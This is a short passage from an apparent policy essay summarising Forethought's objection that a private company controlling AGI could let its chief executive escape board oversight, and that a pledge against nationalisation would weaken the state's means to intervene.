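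Forethought also objects to private control because corporate governance was not designed to handle political power. A chief executive with AGI might outwit the board or stop obeying it. The promise not to nationalise the company would make this harder to correct, because the state would have given up one of its strongest ways to intervene. The state could still enforce its safety laws, as long as it remained stronger than the company.
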